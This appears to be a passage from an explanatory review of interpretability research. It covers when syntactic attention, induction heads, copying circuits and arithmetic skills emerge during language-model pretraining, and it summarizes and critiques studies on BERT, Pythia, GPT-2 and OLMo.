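For each relation, they find the head that guesses best and use its guesses for all words in that relation. The result is an implicit parse, and the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words whose parent it gets right. With invented guesses, the example sentence might give:

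| Word | Relation | True parent | Best head's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | Determiner | dog | dog |
| hungry | Adjective | dog | dog |
| dog | Subject | chased | hungry |
| a | Determiner | cat | cat |
| cat | Direct object | chased | chased |

Four of the five guesses are right, so the UAS is 80%. The score is "unlabeled" because it measures only whether the parent is right, not the name of the relation. But the researchers use that name to choose which head to read the guess from, which makes the task easier than ordinary parsing. The score also does not adjust for the fixed-distance rule, so it can rise when heads learn only to attend to neighbouring words.

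### Two breaks in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base from three seeds on books and Wikipedia. Each step covered 256 passages of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training. The learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000 and the rate was falling steadily, so a change in the schedule can't explain the drop.

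The UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The break in BLiMP accuracy came during the second part of the drop. The models averaged 74% on BLiMP by step 100,000 and gained only one more point over the next 200,000 steps. Accuracy on some BLiMP phenomena fell when the UAS rose. The models also improved abruptly on most tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests in which the model is first trained a little further on each task. That improvement came with the rise in UAS, before the break in BLiMP accuracy.

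The timing depends on details of training. In the public MultiBERTs runs, which use a very similar training setup, UAS had levelled off by step 20,000, and most of the rise in BLiMP also seems to have come before then.

### Rewarding and penalizing attention to syntax

One change can regularly precede another without causing it. To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

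L = L₀ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and the sums run over every word i and each word j whose parent is i. For each such pair,

γ(i, j) = max α_ij + max α_ji,

where each maximum is the largest weight that any head in any layer gives in that direction. A positive λ penalizes attention between grammatically related words, and a negative λ rewards it. Chen and colleagues obtained the parses for this term from an automatic parser.

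The penalty used λ = 0.001, so a single pair can add at most 0.002 to the loss. A 400-word passage contains almost 400 pairs, so the total can approach 0.8. The model can reduce this penalty only by weakening the strongest link between related words, wherever in the network it occurs.

The table shows the averages over three seeds for each kind of training, at steps 100,000 and 300,000:

| Attention to related words | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
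|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74%, then 74% | 74%, then 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 59%, then 63% | 74%, then 77% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 69%, then 73% | 67%, then 62% |
| Penalized until step 3,000 | 1.75, then 1.55 | 74%, then 75% | 75%, then 76% |

When the penalty was on throughout, neither the UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear break. Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the penalized models still scored above chance, which is 50% on BLiMP. Their margin over chance was about 70% of the ordinary models' margin at step 100,000 and about half of it at step 300,000. Some of that margin may not reflect grammar, since models can pass many BLiMP tests using common word sequences. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each setting had only three seeds and the gap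 in BLiMP accuracy between the penalized and ordinary models is roughly twice its standard error at both checkpoints.

Rewarding attention to syntax throughout training lowered the loss early on but left the models much worse at predicting words and on GLUE. It neither harmed nor clearly improved their grammar. Once a model has some SAS, more seems to add little.

### Why a short penalty can help

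The permanently penalized models had a break in their loss at around step 6,000, well before the ordinary models' steep drop, and for a while they predicted words better than the ordinary models. At first, their predictions improved most when a long stretch of text surrounded the hidden word. Their attention was concentrated on a few words, often not the nearest ones. Chen and colleagues infer that these models relied more on the general content of a passage than on its local structure, and that SAS normally competes with this strategy.

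If so, briefly suppressing SAS might let a model benefit from both. Chen and colleagues tried removing the penalty at different steps. Removing it at step 3,000 worked best, and the UAS then rose earlier and further than in ordinary training. At step 100,000, these models had a loss of 1.75, compared with 1.77 for ordinary training, which means they gave the right word about 2% more probability on average. By step 300,000, the two losses were the same. The earlier advantage is also slightly overstated, because Chen and colleagues chose step 3,000 by comparing losses at step 100,000.

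The models performed worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, in the middle of the other strategy's break. When it ended later, they recovered some performance, but their UAS never rose sharply.

### Is SAS really the cause?

The penalty makes BERT worse at predicting words in general, but two comparisons in the table are good evidence that this alone doesn't explain its lower grammar scores. The rewarded models had a higher loss than the penalized ones, yet their BLiMP scores were normal. The penalized models at step 300,000 had almost exactly the same loss as the ordinary models at step 100,000, but scored 62% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for the ordinary models.

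The penalty may also disturb something other than syntax, which is harder to rule out. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so the penalty also discourages heads from attending to neighbouring words, and the penalized models did attend less to nearby words. A penalty on attention to equally close but unrelated words would help separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be a pattern closely associated with SAS. They point out in favour of a link that whenever their interventions moved the rise in UAS to a different step, the break in BLiMP accuracy still came after it.

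The strength of SAS in a finished model doesn't predict how good its grammar is. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy across the 25 MultiBERTs seeds. This would be surprising if every increase in SAS improved grammar, but it is compatible with a threshold. All 25 models may have had enough SAS, leaving other differences to determine their scores. The rewarded models also fit this explanation, since their BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before their UAS levelled off.

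All of these experiments used one architecture, trained to fill in hidden words. Chen and colleagues also say that such abrupt changes might disappear with better training settings.

### Models that predict left to right

In BERT, "dog" and "chased" can each draw on the other. A model that predicts the next word lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words, so "chased" can draw on "dog" but not the other way round. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) adapts UAS to such models by using the single attention weight between each pair of words.

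When a left-to-right model chooses between "chase" and "chases", it has not yet read the verb, so attention from the verb back to its subject can help only with predicting the words that follow. UAS may therefore miss the attention heads that matter most for agreement.

In Pythia models of 70M to 410M parameters, the UAS passed Aoyama and Wilcox's threshold at about 512 million tokens, or around step 256, and BLiMP accuracy then began to climb. This is the same order as in BERT. The results don't show whether the UAS rose suddenly, because a gradual rise would also pass the threshold and Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart at this stage.

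Aoyama and Wilcox also trained small GPT-2 models, with more frequent early checkpoints. With two layers, the UAS rose abruptly between 16 million and 64 million tokens. BLiMP accuracy had been rising since about 4 million tokens. It stopped rising around the time the UAS jumped and then rose again, so only the later gains could depend on SAS.

When they added Chen and colleagues' penalty to the two-layer model, the UAS ended near zero and BLiMP accuracy was lower. A penalty ten times as strong lowered accuracy further. The effect of suppressing SAS therefore also occurs outside BERT, although these models are tiny and the penalty could again be affecting more than syntax.

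In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) followed 60M-parameter models through their first 2,000 steps, using more closely spaced checkpoints, one every 100 steps. They divided BLiMP pairs by whether a key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared in the training text. On five of the six test sets that suited their method, the models usually reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on pairs whose key phrase had appeared than on the other pairs.

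Attention from nouns like "sketch" to determiners like "this" rose in a few heads around the time the models began to handle the unseen phrases. The largest increase was in an early layer for determiners and in later layers for subjects and verbs. The overall training loss fell smoothly, without a steep drop like BERT's. The rise in attention is only correlated with the improvement in grammar, and selecting the heads with the largest increases would find some rising heads even if the two were unrelated.

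### Fit to human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox's main interest was in a different effect of these changes. People read surprising words more slowly, so a language model's surprisal helps to predict how long they spend on each word. Researchers measure how much it helps by fitting two statistical models to the reading times, one with surprisal and one with only simpler properties such as word length and frequency. The benefit is

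ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, found that for most Pythia models this benefit peaks at step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, and then declines even though the models keep getting better at predicting text. They suggest that with more data the models become better than people at predicting words, probably nouns and adjectives above all.

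Aoyama and Wilcox doubted that two billion tokens was a special amount. They proposed that the fit to reading times starts to decline when specialized heads form, including syntactic heads and induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When they varied the batch size of their GPT-2 models, the heads formed at different points in training, and the peak in fit moved with them. Across all their models, the later the heads formed, the later the fit peaked, over a range of three orders of magnitude in training text. This held for three of the four collections of reading times they used. The exception was MECO, in which other researchers have found errors.

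These results are strong evidence against a fixed two-billion-token limit. They are weaker evidence that syntactic heads cause the decline, because a change that speeds up early learning would probably make both the heads and the peak appear earlier. In Pythia, the UAS also passes its threshold after only about a quarter of the tokens it takes for the fit to peak. Induction heads appear much closer to the peak, between one and two billion tokens.

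To look for a cause, Aoyama and Wilcox switched off individual heads and measured the change in fit. If syntactic heads or induction heads were responsible, removing them should have improved the fit more than removing other heads. They calculated 200 correlations, covering five models, five checkpoints of each, four collections of reading times and the two kinds of head. Fewer than half were statistically significant, and none were after correction for the number of tests. The correlations also tended to have opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia.

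Suppressing SAS during training gave clearer results. After 10 billion tokens, the penalized two-layer models tended to fit reading times better than the ordinary one. On the Natural Stories texts, the weaker penalty stopped the decline in fit, and the stronger one led to continued improvement. On the Dundee newspaper texts, the penalized models fitted worse than the ordinary model around the transition, but their fit declined less and was better by the end. Suppressing induction heads had mixed effects. Many of the penalized models still declined somewhat, so SAS is at most part of the explanation.

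### The heads that carry agreement

A head can track grammatical relations without having much effect on a model's predictions. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in a fully trained GPT-2 that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. After "The woman by the window is", the word "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. The researchers forced all four heads to attend only to "window", then measured the model's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its response to "The woman is" and 0 matches its response to "The window is".

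Over 46 such sentences, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. In 12% of simulations, redirecting four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, this happened in only 3.5%. The original four heads have some influence, but the model clearly has other ways to identify the subject. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training, but they could not check because GPT-2's developers released no intermediate checkpoints.

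Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did have checkpoints, from Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. They also chose heads differently, looking for those that change the model's verb when altered rather than those whose attention resembles a parse. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, they examined the attention from "cabinet", where the model has to predict "is" or "are".

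A few heads strongly affect agreement. In the finished Pythia-1B, the right verb is on average about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. When Yao and colleagues replaced one head's output with its average over many sentences, the ratio fell to about 3. So agreement in this model does depend heavily on attention, though the head responsible need not be one that UAS would identify.

The heads also change after the model has learned the rule. At step 512, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the 410M models chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject in a median of 96.9% of pairs. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the same layer carried almost all the information about grammatical number at first. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, while accuracy stayed high. None of the 11 models had the same three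 leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

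## Why do copying and related skills appear abruptly?

A transformer can repeat a name from earlier in a passage only if its attention heads use information from the position where the name occurred. Much of the evidence about sudden learning therefore concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

### How an induction head works

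Suppose a passage begins "Ada Quill wrote to Ben" and later reaches "Then Ada". If the name "Ada Quill" never occurred in the training text, word frequencies and common phrases are no help in predicting "Quill". Two attention heads can predict it together (treating each word as one token):

1. At "Quill", a previous-token head attends to the word before it. It adds a note to the model's internal description of "Quill", recording that the previous word was "Ada".
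2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer compares "Ada" with the notes on all the earlier words. The note on "Quill" matches, so the head attends to "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" towards the output, which raises its probability of coming next.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this a match-and-copy operation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Unlike a table of n-gram counts, it works for any pair of words.

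Without the previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match, because the description of "Quill" contains no trace of "Ada". Without the induction head, the notes do nothing for copying. A simple model shows how this can delay learning. Let a and b be the strengths of the two heads, from 0 to 1, and let the benefit be their product, ab. A small increase in a then adds benefit in proportion to b, and vice versa. If training strengthens each head at a rate equal to that gain, and both start at 0.001, each grows tenfold in every equal stretch of time:

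| Time | Strength of each head | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

For the first two-thirds of the time, the benefit is below 1% of its final value, although both heads are growing steadily. In real training, however, a previous-token head may develop before any induction head does, because it also helps to predict common phrases. Simpler strategies can add to the delay. In their artificial task, Edelman and colleagues found evidence that a model takes longer to reach the pair-counting solution when counting single symbols already works fairly well.

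### The transition at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, first linked these heads to an abrupt change early in language-model training. The researchers followed 34 transformers and identified induction heads by giving the models random tokens repeated in the same order. They also measured how much the models gained from having more text to draw on:

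in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token.

This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. Single-layer models showed none of these changes.

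Predictions for individual words changed as one would expect from copying. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training, and also tested whether the heads cause the learning. They changed the architecture so that each head could match against a mixture of a token and the one before it, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. This is strong evidence of a causal link in small models, but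 Olsson and colleagues did not run removal tests on their largest models.

Later work has questioned how much induction heads contribute to learning a task from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that removing induction heads hurts this ability less than removing "function vector" heads, which carry a compact description of the task. Olsson and colleagues' score measures the benefit of extra context in general, so their result and Yin and Steinhardt's can both be right.

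### What sets the timing

Apart from some runs on a different dataset, Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order. The shared window might therefore reflect their training setup more than anything about transformers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the setup. For a batch of B passages, each C tokens long, they estimate that induction heads begin to form at step

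U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Multiplying by B × C converts this to tokens:

| Training setup | Predicted step | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 passages of 1,024 tokens | about 2,800 | about 46 million |
| 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, as in Pythia | about 390 | about 820 million |

With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens. The formula leaves out model size because size made no significant difference in models from 50M to 7B parameters. The formula gives the time of the first bend in the curve, which is earlier than the time reported by studies that measure when the heads become strong.

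Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. The fit is close partly because the conversion multiplies both numbers by the same B × C, which varies greatly between runs. The formula is still good evidence that models don't all learn to copy at the same token count.

The training text also matters, because a model learns to copy only when copying reliably predicts the next word. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on generated text in which they controlled how often the first word of an earlier pair came back, and how often the same second word then followed. When the first word made up 10% of the relevant positions and the second followed 90% of the time, induction heads formed. When they swapped the two percentages, no induction heads formed, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs.

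### The skill stays while the heads change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied skills that build on copying, using Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a prompt that called for a different answer.

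One task, indirect object identification, was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models got better at choosing the name.

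Pythia models with 410M to 2.8B parameters learned the name task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as fast as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills they need most often to predict their training text, so the order of learning would be the same for every Pythia model.

As with subject–verb agreement, the heads that perform a skill can change while performance holds steady. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model still solved the task in the same three stages: some heads detected the repeated name, others used that information to steer attention away from it, and the rest copied the remaining name or lowered the probability of the repeated one.

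Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover among induction heads in three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia-1B had at least three strong induction heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMo-1B by about 23 billion, and OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its components, by about 20 billion. These figures are upper limits on when the heads formed. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, and a separate check by Xu found a strong induction head in Pythia by 2.1 billion.

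In each model, the first and final groups of induction heads shared only about a third of their combined members. Some of the early heads did drop out. When Xu removed three of them from Pythia soon after they formed, accuracy on a copying test fell by about 10 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference. In OLMoE, one early head stopped copying but still helped by finding earlier occurrences of the current token. Xu had only one run of each model, so which heads change may be a matter of chance.

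### Single prompts and ten seeds

Repeated runs show how much chance affects the timing. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They used one prompt for each of four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|
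| Copying | The last number when a string of numbers appears a second time |
| In-context repetition | "tion" after "atten", which occurred together earlier |
| Pattern completion | The next entry in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John |

A model passed if it gave the right token more probability than any other in its vocabulary. For each run that passed by the end, the researchers used a binary search to find the first checkpoint that passed. They tested a checkpoint in the middle, discarded the half of the run where the change could not be, and repeated this on the remaining half. This works only if a model keeps a skill once it has it, which they checked.

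Some runs of the smaller models never learned the copying prompt, depending on the seed, but all ten runs at 160M and at 410M did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account on Baherwani's website, describes a 410M run in which the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Because probability is a continuous score, a pass mark can't explain the jump. Neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, though, so the jump could have taken up to that long.

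Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether a change in attention was responsible. A head's output is S × V, where S contains the attention weights and V contains the information that each token makes available for copying. They took the last checkpoint that failed a prompt and the first that passed it, and ran the prompt through both. They then replaced S in one head of the earlier model with S from the later model, leaving V and the model's parameters unchanged. After doing this for each head separately, they replaced S simultaneously in the 16 heads where the change had most raised the probability of the right answer.

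This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. On the copying prompt, the important heads included one that had learned to attend to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied. The earlier model could therefore already use the right information once its attention pointed there. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on a new prompt. The experiment also can't show why the model learned these attention patterns when it did.

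A sudden improvement on one prompt doesn't mean the model learned the whole skill at once. Baherwani and colleagues found that different copying prompts became solvable at different times in the same run. Across seven 410M runs, the sets of important heads for any two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen sets, so the prompts rely on some of the same heads. Because the prompts become solvable at different times, a score averaged over many of them would rise more gradually than the score on any one.

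*Language Models “Grok” to Copy* (2024) compares the development of copying to grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the abrupt learning they study, in which the training loss drops suddenly.

### A task with a known attention pattern

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly where a model ought to attend. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built an artificial task with a known answer. The model sees 16 random bits, each 0 or 1, and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits, and these positions stay the same throughout training. In symbols,

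y = Ax mod 2,

where x is the input, y is the output, and A is a table of zeros and ones with three ones in every row. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the first output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11, with values 1, 0 and 1. The sum is 2, which is even, so the output is 0. A model that attends only to inputs 2 and 7 is right half the time, the same as guessing, because input 11 is equally likely to leave the answer as it is or reverse it. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and only one of them is right for each output.

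A one-layer transformer learned this task in jumps. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the right positions for one output. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

The strongest evidence that attention was the obstacle is that the plateaus disappeared when Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the right positions. In a harder version of the task, with eight relevant inputs per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with it.

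The number of possible attention patterns also affects difficulty. Attending to one input or to all 16 was easy, while attending to about half was hardest. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight inputs from 16, more than for any other number of inputs. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* therefore describes learning as a search in which each head is like a lottery ticket, so a model with more heads has more chances to find a useful pattern. In the artificial task, dividing the same total width among more heads helped.

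This could explain why larger Pythia models learn copying earlier, but larger models don't always have more heads. Pythia-1B has only a third as many heads as Pythia-410M, yet both are in the size range that Tigges and colleagues found to be fastest on the name task. Evidently, the number of heads alone doesn't determine speed on that task.

Learning is also more abrupt in the artificial task than it has to be in text, where a partly correct pattern can often improve predictions a little. The relevant positions in the task are fixed, whereas an induction head has to find a new position in every passage. Baherwani and colleagues found that longer sequences lengthened the plateau in a second task with simple patterns, but Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer steps when passages were longer. They suggest that longer passages make the right token harder to find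 but also contain more repeated pairs and put more tokens into each step, and that these advantages outweigh the added difficulty in ordinary text.

### Worse than chance before improving

Some models copy the wrong name for part of training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia on indirect object identification, counting an answer as right if "Mary" had a higher probability than "John". Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below it, and later rose close to 100%. At the 160M model's lowest point, "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout.

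This seems to happen because copying develops before the model can suppress the repeated name. At the low point, Dahiya and Blondin identified a group of heads that favoured the wrong name, then replaced their outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name. On a separate set of prompts, this shifted the model's preference towards the right name at all three sizes they studied in detail. When they replaced the information these heads read at the first "John" with that of another name, the heads supported the other name instead. The heads were therefore copying a particular name, not just responding to repetition.

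In the finished 160M model, one head lowers the probability of the repeated name. At the low point it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, but 1,000 steps later it gave it 85%. Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final weights into the earlier model, and did the same at the other sizes:

| Model | Step of lowest accuracy | Accuracy there | Accuracy with the later head | Share of the eventual gain |
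|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 32% | 69% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 29% | 89% | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 36% | 81% | 41% |

The last column shows the gain in average log P(Mary) − log P(John). One head's weights are enough to reverse the preference on many prompts, but other changes account for much of the final improvement.

The dip is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because accuracy fell below 50% in all nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested at 160M, with an average low of 28%. During the dip, the model usually ranked the wrong name above the right one, but it would rarely have written either. At the 160M model's low point, some other token was the most probable on almost 99% of prompts. This also explains why Baherwani and colleagues found that many small models never pass their version of the task, which requires "Mary" to be more probable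 than every other token, not just "John".

*Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper on the same dip, found that a probe detected repeated names with 99% accuracy when Pythia-160M chose the right name only 41% of the time. A probe reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so the 99% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had learned to detect repetition.

Among the released checkpoints, the 160M model is least accurate at step 2,000. Dahiya and Blondin retrained the model and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). Their run was least accurate at step 2,850. The original run may have been least accurate at a different step, since the two runs' losses still differed by 0.29 at step 1,000, although they were close from step 2,000 onwards.

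The closer spacing of checkpoints also helps to separate copying from suppression. In the new run, the copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only after copying has made the repeated name likely, or the order may depend on the training text. To find out, researchers would have to change the text or interfere with copying during training, and see whether suppression then appears at a different step.

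## When does arithmetic appear?

Arithmetic appears later than copying from earlier in a passage. Copying doesn't help a model with a new sum, because the passage doesn't contain the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps. The earliest checkpoint that did simple arithmetic well was at step 23,000, after about 48 billion tokens. By comparison, Pythia-1B gets over 90% of subject–verb agreement pairs right by 4 billion tokens. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) also finds that a model mainly learns syntax and other regularities of language before it learns to calculate.

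Arithmetic tasks vary widely in difficulty. "37 + 24 =" needs a single operation. In a word problem, the model also has to work out which operation to use. In a multistep calculation, one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets 60% of single operations right solves only 13% of four-step problems, while one that gets 90% right solves 66%. The ability to solve multistep problems can therefore seem to appear late and quickly, even if the model is only getting steadily better at single operations.

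### From kindergarten to eighth grade

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, Amber and Pythia-12B on 44 skills from the Common Core, a school curriculum that 41 US states use. The skills range from kindergarten, where students compare two numbers up to 10, to eighth grade, where they solve pairs of simultaneous equations.

Models may have seen the problems in older tests during training, so Mishra and colleagues generated new ones. A program wrote each problem in symbols, and GPT-4 turned it into words. GPT-4 then translated the words back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answer had changed. The models could write out their working, but the researchers scored only the final answer. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) adds that the prompts included two example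 problems to show the format.

In all three models, accuracy generally rose earlier on skills from lower grades, although the training text was not arranged by difficulty. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the text people write about mathematics builds harder skills on easier ones. A simpler explanation is that problems from higher grades tend to need more steps, which would produce much the same order. The match with school is also a loose one, because it rests on averages over four groups of grades, and several individual skills don't fit:

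| Skill | What the models did | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number powers, such as 2³ (grade 6) | Learned them very quickly | There are few small powers, so a model can memorize them |
| Adding and subtracting decimals (grade 7) | Learned them earlier than fractions | 0.28 + 0.45 looks much like 28 + 45 |
| Adding and subtracting fractions (grade 7) | Learned them slowly or not at all | 7/3 + 2/5 first needs a common denominator |
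| Word problems with one or two steps (grade 2) | Did worse on them than on adding up to four two-digit numbers, most clearly in Pythia | The wording is harder than the calculation |

These reasons are hypotheses. Another hypothesis for decimals, from Mishra and colleagues, is that a model may split them into tokens in much the same way as whole numbers. Problems with larger answers also aren't always harder for a model, even though they would be for a child. Amber consistently did better on problems with two-digit answers than on those with one-digit answers.

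Mishra and colleagues found that all the skills tended to improve smoothly, and none appeared at a single step. Scoring only the final answer usually makes a curve look steeper, so smooth curves under this score are fairly good evidence against a sudden jump in a whole skill. They are weaker evidence against sudden jumps on individual problems, because each curve averages over roughly 100 problems.

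The models also had to answer follow-up questions that changed a number in the problem or added new information. They got better at these as they got better at the original problems, which suggests they weren't only reacting to familiar wording. But the gap between the two scores tended to widen during training. Mishra and colleagues think this is because the models were solving harder problems, which have harder follow-ups.

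### Common and rare numbers

Biderman and colleagues looked at single operations, and asked whether Pythia does better with numbers that occur often in its training text. Their questions combined a first number from 0 to 99 with a second from 1 to 50, as in "What is 24 times 7?" For each checkpoint, they counted how often each first number had occurred in the text the model had processed so far. For multiplication, they then calculated

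performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of first numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With 100 possible first numbers, this compares the ten most common with the ten rarest, averaging over the second numbers. These are the gaps, in percentage points, when the prompt included four solved examples:

| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
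| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

A large gap limits how accurate a model can be on each group of questions. The 12B model's gap of 75.6 percentage points at the end of training means that it gets at least 75.6% of the questions with common numbers right, and at most 24.4% of those with rare ones. A small gap could mean that a model does well on both groups or badly on both. The 160M model almost certainly does badly on both, since Biderman and colleagues report that small models rarely get the answers right.

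They describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters start to show a link between accuracy and frequency that earlier checkpoints lack. They also base this claim on a test of factual questions, but the multiplication results don't support it. The 12B model's gap had already reached over 60% of its final size by step 65,000. It grew by 11 to 18 points in each of the first four intervals, and the largest increase came before step 65,000. The 2.8B model fits the description a little better, because its gap barely changed between steps 39,000 and 65,000 and then grew again. But that gap had already more than doubled by step 39,000.

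Six checkpoints are too few to establish a phase change, because they are 26,000 steps (about 55 billion tokens) apart and each interval covers 18% of the run. They do show that the 12B model's gap did not appear all at once. EleutherAI has released 25 more checkpoints between each consecutive pair, so anyone could check for smaller jumps.

The gap also depended on the prompt. At the end of training, the 2.8B model's gap was 4.0 points without solved examples and 66.0 points with four. The model evidently used much of what it had learned about multiplication only when the prompt demonstrated the task.

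It is also unclear how much frequency itself contributes to the gap. The most common numbers in English text probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are the easiest to multiply by. A fairer test would compare common and rare numbers of similar difficulty, such as 50 and 70, or change how often a number occurs in the training text and retrain the model.

### How simple patterns pick an answer

If a model used a general method, like the one children learn for long multiplication, its accuracy would probably drop less on rare numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that models rely on less general methods. They studied neurons, the units in a part of each layer called the feed-forward network. A neuron responds to some pattern in the input and can then raise the scores of particular candidates for the next token.

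They mostly analyzed Llama 3 8B and found similar results in other models, including Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the layers then raise the scores of possible answers. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple numerical patterns, such as an even first number or an answer within a certain range.

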